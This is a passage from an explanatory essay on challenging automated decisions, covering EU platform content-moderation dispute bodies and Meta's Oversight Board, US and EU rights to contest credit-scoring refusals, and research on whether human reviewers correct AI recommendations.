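| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% | – |

If defaults count as wins, users won 9,092 cases, or 88%. But a default shows only that the platform failed to supply the content. It settles the case without showing who was right, much as a forfeit settles a football match without showing who played better. The platforms were therefore wrong in between 17% of these disputes, if they were right in every case the Centre could not examine, and 88%, if they were wrong in all of those cases. The default decisions are not evidence for either end of that range over the other.

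The 59% figure is not representative of all disputes either, because about three-quarters of the reviewed cases were about posts that platforms had left up, whereas most defaults were about suspended accounts. By the Centre's rounded totals, about 5,100 defaults involved accounts, 1,200 involved removed posts and 1,100 involved posts left up. Among the cases it reviewed, the Centre overturned 35% of account suspensions, 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave content up. At those rates, it would have overturned about 3,100 of the defaults if it had reviewed them. Adding the 1,714 decisions it did overturn gives about 4,800, or 47% of all disputes.

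That estimate is uncertain because the 35% comes from fewer than 150 accounts, and platforms may have chosen to send files they expected would help them win. The estimate is still well below both 59% and 88%.

There is a similar gap at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work there, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review.

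### Suspended accounts

By March 2026, the Centre had received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions. More than 5,000 were eligible, but the Centre could examine the content in fewer than 150 of them. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

To review a ban, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. The Centre says platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find the post, or send only the user's profile text. Some platforms argue that Article 21 does not cover bans for repeatedly sharing suspect content, which the Centre disputes. Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations" (*Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*).

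YouTube gave a fuller defence in October 2025, when it was not yet sharing any content. A spokesperson told Courthouse News (*EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*) that the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards and that YouTube would not hand over user data without an agreement that complied with EU data protection law. The spokesperson added that creators could still challenge removals through YouTube's own appeals system.

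The privacy concern is reasonable, because an account file may contain private messages and other people's data. But in a suspension case the account holder has asked for the review, and sharing one public post reveals little that was secret. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content, so the problem could be solved.

The point about internal appeals is weaker. Platforms review far more cases internally than any outside body could, but they are judging their own decisions. YouTube's 9.6% reversal rate is the lowest of the large services that Maynard lists. This may be because its first decisions are unusually good or because its reviewers are unusually reluctant to change them. Someone outside the company would have to examine a sample of the files to find out which.

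If a platform does not respond, the Centre decides in the user's favour by default. The platform can still pay the fee and leave the ban in place, so the user may win and remain unable to log in. Michigan's unemployment agency also decided cases by default, but it ruled against claimants who did not respond.

Platforms do not always carry out decisions that overturn their own. RTÉ reported that by August 2025 Meta had carried out about half of the Centre's overturn decisions to which it had responded, around 100 cases, and TikTok 10 out of 20. At User Rights, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and 53% of LinkedIn cases, but in fewer than 7% of Meta cases. All these platforms are subject to the same law, so much of the gap is probably due to differences in how willing each company is to cooperate. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under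 Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed in 2026, likewise concludes that the system works but depends on cooperation in good faith.

### A post restored after two months

The Centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision. If interest in a post halves every week, a post restored after one day can still reach about 91% of the audience it had left when it was removed. That share falls to 15% after 19 days, the average Courthouse News gives for new disputes in August 2025, and to less than 0.2% after 65 days. Restoring the post that late is a little like reviewing a goal after an early whistle, because nobody can recreate the audience it would have had.

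Some content keeps its value for longer. In December 2025 a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the picture in March 2026, when it was probably still worth almost as much to the photographer. A late decision can also clear a user's record. The Centre found that a Romanian user's post was not hate speech and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the "strike" against the account. TikTok did both. A shop that sells through Instagram loses income every day its account is suspended, but its owner will still want the account back after two months.

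A single 90-day limit suits a photograph much better than a call to join a protest on Saturday. Dispute bodies could take urgent cases first, as CAS does at the Olympic Games. They can also give the platform an early chance to reverse its decision. User Rights forwards the complainant's explanation to the platform at the start, and platforms corrected their decisions at that stage in 35.8% of its completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

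### Posts that stay up

Delay has the opposite effect when a harmful post stays online during the review. In March 2026 the non-profit Vigilia Tech sent the Centre hundreds of disputes over racist comments on Instagram about a match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many compared Black players to monkeys. By the time of its report, the Centre had examined 20 and found that all broke Meta's rules, but several were still online.

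The DSA gives complaint rights to people who report content as well as those who post it, and Article 20 covers decisions "whether or not to remove" it. The Centre reviewed more than 2,100 decisions to leave posts up. It disagreed with the platform in 80% of 45 fraud cases and 70% of 1,433 hate speech cases, but in only 31% of 310 misinformation cases. The Centre can review these disputes more easily than account suspensions because it can follow the link to the post if the platform sends nothing.

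More than 1,000 of the reviewed posts came from three civil society organisations that monitor hate speech. The organisations probably chose clear examples, so the results are a poor guide to how much hate speech platforms miss. The Centre overturned 83% of the 291 TikTok decisions on potential hate speech that it reviewed. A BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished describes this figure as the share of potential hate speech on TikTok that "was not taken down", but the sample doesn't include TikTok's other decisions on hate speech.

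People who report illegal content may fare much worse in platforms' internal appeals. Arimont cites a HateAid investigation that found that 24% of internal complaints about negative decisions succeeded in 2024, but only 7.2% in 2025. HateAid's complaints are a small and particular group, so these figures do not contradict the Commission's overall 30%, but they suggest that a high average, which includes millions of restored product listings, can hide poor results for people trying to get abuse removed.

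When a person who reported a post seeks review of the platform's decision to leave it up, the post's author is affected but is not a party. If the platform then removes the post, the author should receive a statement of reasons and can complain in turn. But Article 21 lets a platform refuse to engage with a dispute body once a dispute about the same content and the same grounds has been resolved. Read literally, this could prevent the author from getting an outside review because the person who reported the post has already had one. A fairer reading would limit the refusal to repeat disputes by the same person. Alternatively, the body could invite the author to comment before it decides.

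### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, has stronger powers over a very small number of cases. It began work in 2020, and its members include academics and former journalists. It selects the appeals it hears and can uphold or overturn Meta's decision. Its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* distinguishes three types of case. Standard cases get an in-depth review, expedited cases have urgent consequences, and summary cases are those in which Meta reverses its decision after the Board selects the case. Meta must carry out the Board's decisions in all three. In a standard case from 2026, the Board overturned Meta's decision on an AI-generated sexualised video that a user had reported.

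The Board can also recommend changes to the rules, which Meta is free to reject. Because a policy applies to every user, one accepted recommendation may correct more decisions than thousands of individual appeals. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered, though not always accepted, by December 2025. According to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a Board report published that month put the share implemented at 75%.

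That share probably overstates the Board's influence. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gave a nearly identical figure, 74%, but it included recommendations still in progress and ones Meta described as work it already did. Some changes are easier to trace. Meta began to label AI-made or altered content after the Board's recommendations. Instagram posts with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" ("death to Khamenei") rose by 29% after the Board's decision on Iranian protest content, although events in Iran also influence how often people use the slogan.

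The Board will never hear the cases of most users whose posts Meta removes, while the Centre takes every eligible dispute but cannot make Meta comply with its decisions. Account bans have been a gap in both. The Board planned a pilot in 2026 to review decisions that remove or affect accounts. Because Meta must carry out the Board's case decisions, a few rulings on bans could achieve more than several thousand default decisions by the Centre.

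### Whether mass appeals are workable

Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, so they have good reason to worry about the number of appeals. Sullivan and colleagues, who draw on the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership's work with online platforms, argue that the present fees reward quantity over quality. All eleven certified bodies are free to users, and the platform pays even when it wins. Users choose which body hears their case, so a body that charges them will lose business to one that doesn't. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026.

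In a laboratory experiment from 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had participants play a game that imitated content moderation. Adding an outside dispute body made the platform's decisions more accurate. But complainants had to pay a nontrivial fee, and the platform refunded it and paid the dispute body only if they won. The European Commission's first draft of the Digital Services Act followed this fee model, but the final law did not.

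The experiment also made the body's decisions binding, so bringing back the fee alone would not recreate the experiment's conditions. While most cases end by default, a fee would deter few weak complaints, because a user who pays €10 and gets it back in 88% of cases loses an average of €1.20. If platforms supplied the content, users would lose about 41% of cases at the Centre's present rate, and the average cost would rise to about €4.10. Regulators therefore have little reason to introduce a fee before they have dealt with the missing content.

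A more serious worry is that users choose the dispute body and platforms pay it per case, so a body that often sides with users may attract more work. The Act caps fees at the body's costs and forbids linking its members' pay to outcomes, which reduces this incentive but does not remove it. *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), from the industry association CCIA Europe, also criticises the Act for requiring "necessary" expertise without defining it, which leaves each national regulator to set its own standard. Publishing reasons would help, because outsiders could compare how different bodies treat similar posts.

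Some people abuse complaint systems, and Article 23 requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints. Platforms did this 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for 92% of the suspensions. YouTube issued more than one suspension for every five complaints it decided. Platforms must assess each case individually, considering how many complaints the person made and what share were unfounded. YouTube may face an exceptional amount of abuse, but so many suspensions need an explanation before they are treated as a measure of bad faith.

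The number of appeals is also manageable for the largest platforms. They had 45.3 million internal complaints with known outcomes in six months, or about 246,000 a day. Reviewing them would take about 1,000 eight-hour shifts a day if an employee spent two minutes on each, and about 2,600 at five minutes. Companies of this size can afford that, and the 17.7 million decisions reversed in the same period suggest that the system is workable. The out-of-court bodies add only about 80 disputes a day in total.

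Platforms can reduce that work by correcting the causes of mistakes. Hughes attributes many mistakes to poor understanding of context, limited language skills and users who evade filters, for example by replacing letters in slurs with symbols. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026), he argues that even non-binding decisions reveal such patterns when campaigners and regulators look at many of them together. The Commission will have an opportunity to do so in its evaluation of the DSA, for which it requested evidence on 4 December 2026. The evaluation will cover both internal complaints and out-of-court disputes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

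## Disputes over automated credit decisions

Users can ask a platform to reconsider removing their post, but Americans generally have no equivalent right when a bank refuses them a loan. Applicants can learn the bank's reasons and correct false entries in their credit files, but the bank does not have to look at their applications again. European law gives applicants more rights, including a right to human review that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. A lender can still refuse the loan after a proper review.

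### From a credit file to a refusal

A credit reporting agency collects records of people's debts and payments from lenders such as banks and card companies. A scoring program uses a person's file to calculate a score that predicts how likely they are to repay. The lender compares the score with a cut-off and often automatically refuses applicants who fall below it.

Lenders set the cut-off by weighing profit against loss. Suppose a lender earns $800 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on one that she does not. If p is the chance of default, the loan is worth making when

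(1 − p) × 800 > p × 6,000,

which means p must be below 800/6,800, or about 11.8%. A second lender that earns only $400 on a good loan has to stop at 400/6,400, or 6.25%. An applicant with an 8% risk of default will get a loan from the first lender and a refusal from the second, and neither has made a mistake.

Suppose a scoring program starts everyone at 640 points, adds 5 for each year of credit history, subtracts 1 for each percentage point of the card limit in use, and subtracts 80 for a recent default. This applicant has eight years of credit history, uses 30% of her card limit and has never defaulted. Her correct score is 640 + 40 − 30 = 650. The first lender's cut-off is 620, so she should get the loan.

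If the agency has put a stranger's default in her file because the two share a name, her score falls to 570 and the lender refuses her. Anyone who compares the record with her identity documents can see that it is wrong.

Now suppose her file is accurate, but her card company does not report credit limits and the program treats a card with a missing limit as fully used. It subtracts 100 points instead of 30, giving her a score of 580. Correcting the file will not help her because nothing in it is false. The program has a shared error, which also lowers the scores of the card company's other customers.

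Finally, suppose she applies to the second lender, whose stricter limit corresponds to 660 points. Her correct score of 650 is too low. She may dislike the policy, but there is no error for a reviewer to find.

### Reasons and corrections in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, also requires lenders to explain refusals. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to name the main factors that counted against her, so saying only that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The lender does not have to explain how or why those factors counted against her.

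A notice like this works well for the stranger's default, since the applicant knows that she never defaulted. It works less well for the missing card limit, because "proportion of credit limit in use" would be a truthful reason, but the notice need not show that the program used 100% when the real figure was 30%. The stricter lender's notice might list her card use and the length of her history, which would suggest that she had done something wrong, when the lender's cut-off made the difference.

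Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any entry. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete an entry that is wrong or that it cannot verify. In football's video review, by contrast, the original decision stands if there is doubt about it.

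The protection depends on what counts as verification. An agency usually asks the company that supplied the entry whether the entry is correct. If that company's records contain the same mistake, its confirmation adds no evidence.

In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their reports from the three national agencies with expert help. About 26% found at least one error that might matter to a lender. After they disputed the errors, the agencies changed at least one report for 206 people, which was about four in five of those who disputed an entry and 21% of the whole group. The scores of 129 people changed, but only 52 people, about one in twenty participants, moved into a better risk category. The study is old, but its participants had not necessarily noticed a problem beforehand, unlike the people counted in complaint figures.

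Once the agency has removed the stranger's default, the applicant can apply again with a score of 650. Some lenders will reconsider the old application if she asks, but federal law gives her no general right to reconsideration. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that applicants can sue lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for damages and equitable relief (court orders other than payment). But they have to show that the lender broke the Act, for instance by discriminating or by failing to give proper reasons, so a lender that followed the Act but misjudged the risk is not liable.

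### Guidance withdrawn, duties unchanged

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for both laws' main regulations. In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. A lender could not excuse a vague notice by saying that nobody understood its model. The following year, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not tick reasons on the Bureau's sample form if those reasons did not accurately describe the refusal.

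The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it also withdrew documents on how agencies should investigate disputes and on matching records to people by name alone, the practice that attributed somebody else's default to the applicant in the example. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 withdrawn documents in all.

The duty to give specific reasons survives the withdrawal of the guidance because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, neither of which contains an exception for complicated models. Russell Vought, the Bureau's acting director, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the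 documents in litigation. An applicant who receives a vague notice therefore still has a claim, but she has less reason to expect the regulator to pursue it.

A later rule, which the Bureau published on 22 April 2026 and which took effect on 21 July, may matter more for flawed models. It removes from Regulation B all references to disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking criterion can be unlawful discrimination if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes the rule's other subjects as lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and the discouragement of people from applying, so the duty to give reasons is unchanged.

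If the card company in the example mainly served one ethnic group, the missing-limit error would lower that group's scores, although nobody intended it to. A disparate impact claim is the natural way to challenge such an error across many cases. Private plaintiffs may still try to bring one, but Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the Act. A single refused applicant would struggle to bring such a case anyway, because she cannot see anyone else's score.

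Some US states have tried to add a right of appeal. Colorado's 2024 law on AI, as first passed, let people correct wrong data and appeal adverse decisions in areas including lending, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, let people opt out of some automated decisions unless the business offers an appeal to a person with authority to change the result. But California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks and credit agencies handle under federal law, so the regulations may do little for people who are refused credit.

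### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

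Credit agencies could argue that they only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice examined this defence in its SCHUFA judgment (CJEU, 2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them.

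The court applied the three conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

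The alternative would have left a gap in OQ's protection. SCHUFA could have denied any duty to explain the score because it did not decide on the loan, and the bank could not have explained the score because it generally lacked the information to do so.

The ruling leaves open, in each new case, whether the lender draws strongly on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score would clearly draw strongly on it. If another bank's staff check payslips and accept half of such applicants, the same score may not count as a decision there. The court set no percentage, and applicants cannot find out how often a bank departs from the scores it buys.

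In a judgment on the same day, the court dealt with records that were true but too old. For three years, German agencies kept records of people's release from their remaining debts after insolvency, although the public register deleted this information after six months. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), this release is meant to let people return to economic life, and agencies may not keep the record longer than the register does. After that, people can have it deleted. They are also entitled to a full court review if a data protection authority rejects their complaint. An American-style dispute procedure that looks only for errors would have missed the problem, because the entries were accurate.

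OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the judgment came in December 2023. It did not award her a loan, and the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for the scoring.

### What the company has to explain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A case about a phone contract showed that this phrase left much unresolved. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that an Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good.

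An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the company had neither given CK meaningful information nor adequately explained why it could not. CK had to go back to court to enforce the decision, and the judges there did not know exactly what to order. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that the description must let the person understand which of her data the company used.

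Handing over a mathematical formula does not satisfy this duty, but the court suggested that it may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result. The usefulness of this depends on the example the company chooses. If the applicant with the missing card limit learns that "30% card use instead of 100%" would have raised her score to 650, she can see the error at once. If the company tells her that eight more years of credit history would have raised her score from 580 to 620, this is true but helps her only with recourse, not with contesting the refusal.

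If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. SCHUFA made that judgement itself when it refused OQ's request. An outside check is a sensible compromise, since a competitor might exploit a complete list of weights, but nobody could copy a model from an explanation of one applicant's card use.

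### A human review that may still end in refusal

The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225*, gives applicants a more specific right to human intervention. Under Article 18, a consumer can obtain it whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on such processing, so a lender might avoid that article, but not the directive, by having an employee take a real part in each decision.

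Under Article 18 of the directive, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her without delay that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result. It must also keep the information behind the assessment, which the reviewer can then check. The article does not name an outside reviewer, set a deadline for the answer or say how strong the evidence of error must be. The directive also does not settle whether a person reviewing a score makes better decisions than the program.

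| Feature | Disputing a US credit report | A US lender's refusal | Review under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | The person in the file | No general right to a review | An applicant whose assessment involved automated processing |
| Deadline | Agency normally has 30 days | 30 days for the notice of refusal | None in Article 18 |
| Reasons and evidence | Free copy of the report after a refusal | Main reasons for refusal | Explanation of the assessment, and a chance to respond |
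| Reviewer | The agency, which asks the source of the entry | The lender, if it agrees | A person at the lender |
| Threshold for overturning | An entry the agency cannot verify must go | None set | None in Article 18 |
| Effect while pending | The entry usually stays | The refusal stands | The refusal stands |
| Remedy | A corrected file | None, unless the lender broke the law | A new decision, which may be another refusal |
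| Reach | Every lender that uses the corrected file | One application | One application |

Many Europeans do not yet have this right in practice. Member states had to pass national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later. According to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026), the European Commission sent formal notices to 23 countries in January 2026. On 1 October it gave 16 countries that had still not fully complied, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, two months to comply or risk a court case and financial penalties.

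Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reports that Spain had not approved its reform by the November 2026 deadline. Austria was ready with a Consumer Credit Act 2026. Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) records that the Austrian retail association welcomed protection against excessive debt but warned of high bureaucratic costs. Italy has also passed a decree, but Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) notes that its adaptation period may depend on further central bank rules.

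The delay matters because a directive normally binds governments and does not by itself give a consumer rights against a private bank. Someone refused a loan in Spain can rely on the GDPR, which applies directly, but probably not on the wider right to a review. In countries that have put the directive into national law, that right also applies to small purchases, because the directive covers many "buy now, pay later" offers that used to be exempt.

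The EU's AI Act adds duties for those who build and use credit-scoring systems. It classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for systems that detect financial fraud. Developers must meet standards on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and people can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them. When the Act passed in 2024, the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. These duties might prevent an error like the missing card limit, or help someone find it, but they do not give the applicant an appeal.

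### Applying to another lender

Lenders can reply that a refused borrower needs no appeal because she can go elsewhere. A football team has only one referee, and a claimant has only one benefits agency, but a borrower may have dozens of lenders to choose from. Applying to another lender may take minutes, while a review could take weeks. If the second lender in the example refuses her because of its strict cut-off, she can get the loan from the first without waiting for an appeal.

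This argument assumes that lenders judge her separately. If five lenders each have an even chance of refusing her and decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%. But if all five see the stranger's default, they may all refuse her for that reason. Lenders that buy the same score will also repeat the missing-limit error. In the market that the German court described in OQ's case, a new application would have been a poor substitute for a review.

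Sharing credit data lets a new lender see that an applicant has repaid her debts elsewhere, and it can stop people from borrowing more than they can afford. Article 19 of the European Union directive therefore opens national credit databases to supervised lenders from other member states. However, wider sharing also spreads false entries to more lenders, which strengthens the case for correcting them quickly.

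The preamble to the directive, European Union (2023), proposes that consumers should learn within 30 days that a missed payment has gone into a database, for example through an email asking them to check the entry. Lenders should also tell anyone they refuse because of a database which database they consulted and what kinds of data they considered. The early warning is more valuable, because consumers can dispute the entry before any lender has acted on it.

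Another lender may also accept her but charge more. On a $10,000 loan repaid monthly over three years, a borrower pays about $11,450 in total at 9% interest and about $13,010 at 18%. If the false default pushes her into the higher rate, it costs her about $1,560, even though no lender refused her. She could not get a review under a system that offers one only after a refusal. Article 18 may cover her case, since the right applies when the assessment uses automated processing, whether or not the lender refuses the loan.

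Applying to another lender is therefore a good remedy when the applicant merely dislikes a lender's policy, but a poor one when the applicant's record is wrong. If the model is flawed, whether applying elsewhere helps depends on how many lenders use that model, which the applicant is unlikely to know.

### What a successful challenge can restore

A tribunal can order a benefits agency to pay because a statute defines who is entitled to the money, but most loan applicants have no statutory entitlement to credit. Under the preamble to the European Union directive, a lender may refuse credit even after a positive assessment, and a review need not lead to a loan. Article 18 also forbids lending unless the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. A reviewer who finds that the lender used a false record can have the assessment redone, but cannot order a loan that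 the corrected assessment does not support.

There are good reasons for this limit. If a tribunal forced the lender in the example to accept an applicant with a 20% risk of default, the lender would expect to lose 0.2 × $6,000 − 0.8 × $800 = $560. The borrower could suffer too, since a loan she cannot repay leaves her with debts and a real default in her file. By contrast, a wrongly restored benefit rarely harms the person who won the appeal.

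A lender may choose its own policy, but that does not justify keeping a refusal after its only stated reason has turned out to be false. If correcting an applicant's data raises her score from 570 to 650, and the cut-off was 620 when she applied, the lender should either approve the loan or give a new reason. It could still set the cut-off at 660 for everyone. Without this duty, the lender could claim to have reviewed the decision when it had only corrected her data and left the refusal in place.

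Delay also limits the remedy. If the loan was for a house that somebody else has since bought, a new approval will not get the applicant that house, and interest rates may have risen. Compensation could cover part of the loss, but she would have to show that the lender would have approved her with the right data. This is hard to prove because the lender could have refused her anyway. A quick recheck of a disputed entry while the offer is still open would help her more than a thorough review six months later.

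The directive treats a mistake in the borrower's favour differently. Once a lender has signed the agreement, it may not cancel the loan or change it to her disadvantage because it assessed her creditworthiness incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. By the time the lender finds its mistake, she may have spent the money, and the lender was in a position to check before it signed.

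## Review by a person, by another system, or across many cases at once

The right to have a person reconsider a credit refusal rests on the assumption that the person will notice what the program got wrong, as does much of the policy on automated decisions. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes keeping a "human in the loop" as fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. Recent experiments support the assumption only under certain conditions. When the same error affects many cases, even an excellent reviewer who sees one appeal at a time will leave most of them uncorrected.

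### A right to contest and a right to a human

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. American proposals mostly try to regulate systems in advance, and Kaminski and Urban would add this right to such rules. They look for models in procedures that already settle private disputes in large numbers. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, for example, a cardholder can dispute a charge in writing, and the card company may not collect the disputed amount while it investigates. Contesting a decision therefore need not involve a court hearing.

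A right to contest a decision also doesn't have to be a right to have a person review it. If a borrower proves that a default on her record belongs to a stranger, her challenge succeeds even if a program reads the proof and corrects her score. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues only against the right to a human decision-maker. He considers four justifications for it: that it would make decisions more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and that relying on machines has bad wider effects. He finds that none of them supports a general right. One of his examples on accuracy is Flint, Michigan, where public pressure led the city to drop an effective program for finding defective water pipes and return to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate.

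Huq also doubts that scattered individuals can use such a right to reduce the power of a state or a large company. He would replace it with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which requires at least sound training data and the industry's usual standard of performance. He limits this right to predictions with enough historical data, and excludes decisions with an ethical component.

In one of Huq's own examples, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused housing assistance until one conscientious employee looked into the result. A program can be well calibrated over thousands of applicants and still attach another woman's record to Taylor. She needs a way to correct her file. Huq's alternative leaves this out, and the right he proposes is better suited to an auditor or a court that can examine the whole model.

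Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot do the oversight these policies assign them. He added that the promise of oversight makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty program and lets the agency and the vendor blame whoever was supposed to catch the mistake. Green would require an agency to justify using the program at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and would have the public review both before the program starts. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines the reasons for the European right to a human decision, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts".

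### How often people correct a machine

When Huq wrote, he found no strong evidence that people rely too much on machine-learning systems, but more evidence has appeared since. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the suggestions beforehand so that between 53% and 100% were correct, depending on the participant.

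On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers chose the right answer this often:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |

A wrong suggestion from the chatbot halved caseworkers' accuracy, which fell most on questions they could usually answer by themselves. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, and those whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored only 76%. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04 with its actual accuracy, and they followed good and bad chatbots about equally often.

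The bottom row gives two quantities for the earlier model of a review's value. The chance that a person corrects a wrong answer (d) is 0.185, and the chance that she makes a right one wrong (f) is 0.27. If a program answered 85% of these questions correctly and caseworkers had the final say, the share of correct answers would be 0.85 × 0.73 + 0.15 × 0.185, or about 65%. Giving caseworkers the final say would improve on the program only if the program was right less than about 41% of the time.

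That is a poor result for human oversight, but the experiment did not resemble a proper appeal. The researchers asked participants not to consult manuals or the internet, and there was no claimant to question. These caseworkers also help people apply for many different programmes, and do not decide eligibility for a government agency. The experiment does fairly well at measuring a common form of AI-assisted decision, in which an employee with many cases to get through sees little more than a recommendation.

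The way a program presents its help can change the result considerably. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested how well people reporting illegal content chose the legal provision it violated. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a conventional explanation of its answer were right in 46% of 150 trials. With an "evaluative" design, which sets out evidence for and against the options instead of defending one, they were right in 74%.

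In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court gives against somebody who has not responded to a claim. Reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without one, and 24% to 34% faster. The assistant gave citations for its answers, so reviewers could check them against the documents. This fits earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A caseworker who sees only a fraud score of 87 has nothing to check, whereas she can check a quoted payslip in seconds.

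### What makes a second look independent

A reviewer can be honest, trained and employed by another organisation, and still have no way to discover an error. If an agency recorded somebody else's wages as the claimant's and sends the reviewer only that record, the wrong figure will look right to her. Independence depends first on evidence, so the reviewer needs the original documents or the claimant's own account. This is one reason oral hearings may do so much better than decisions on the papers.

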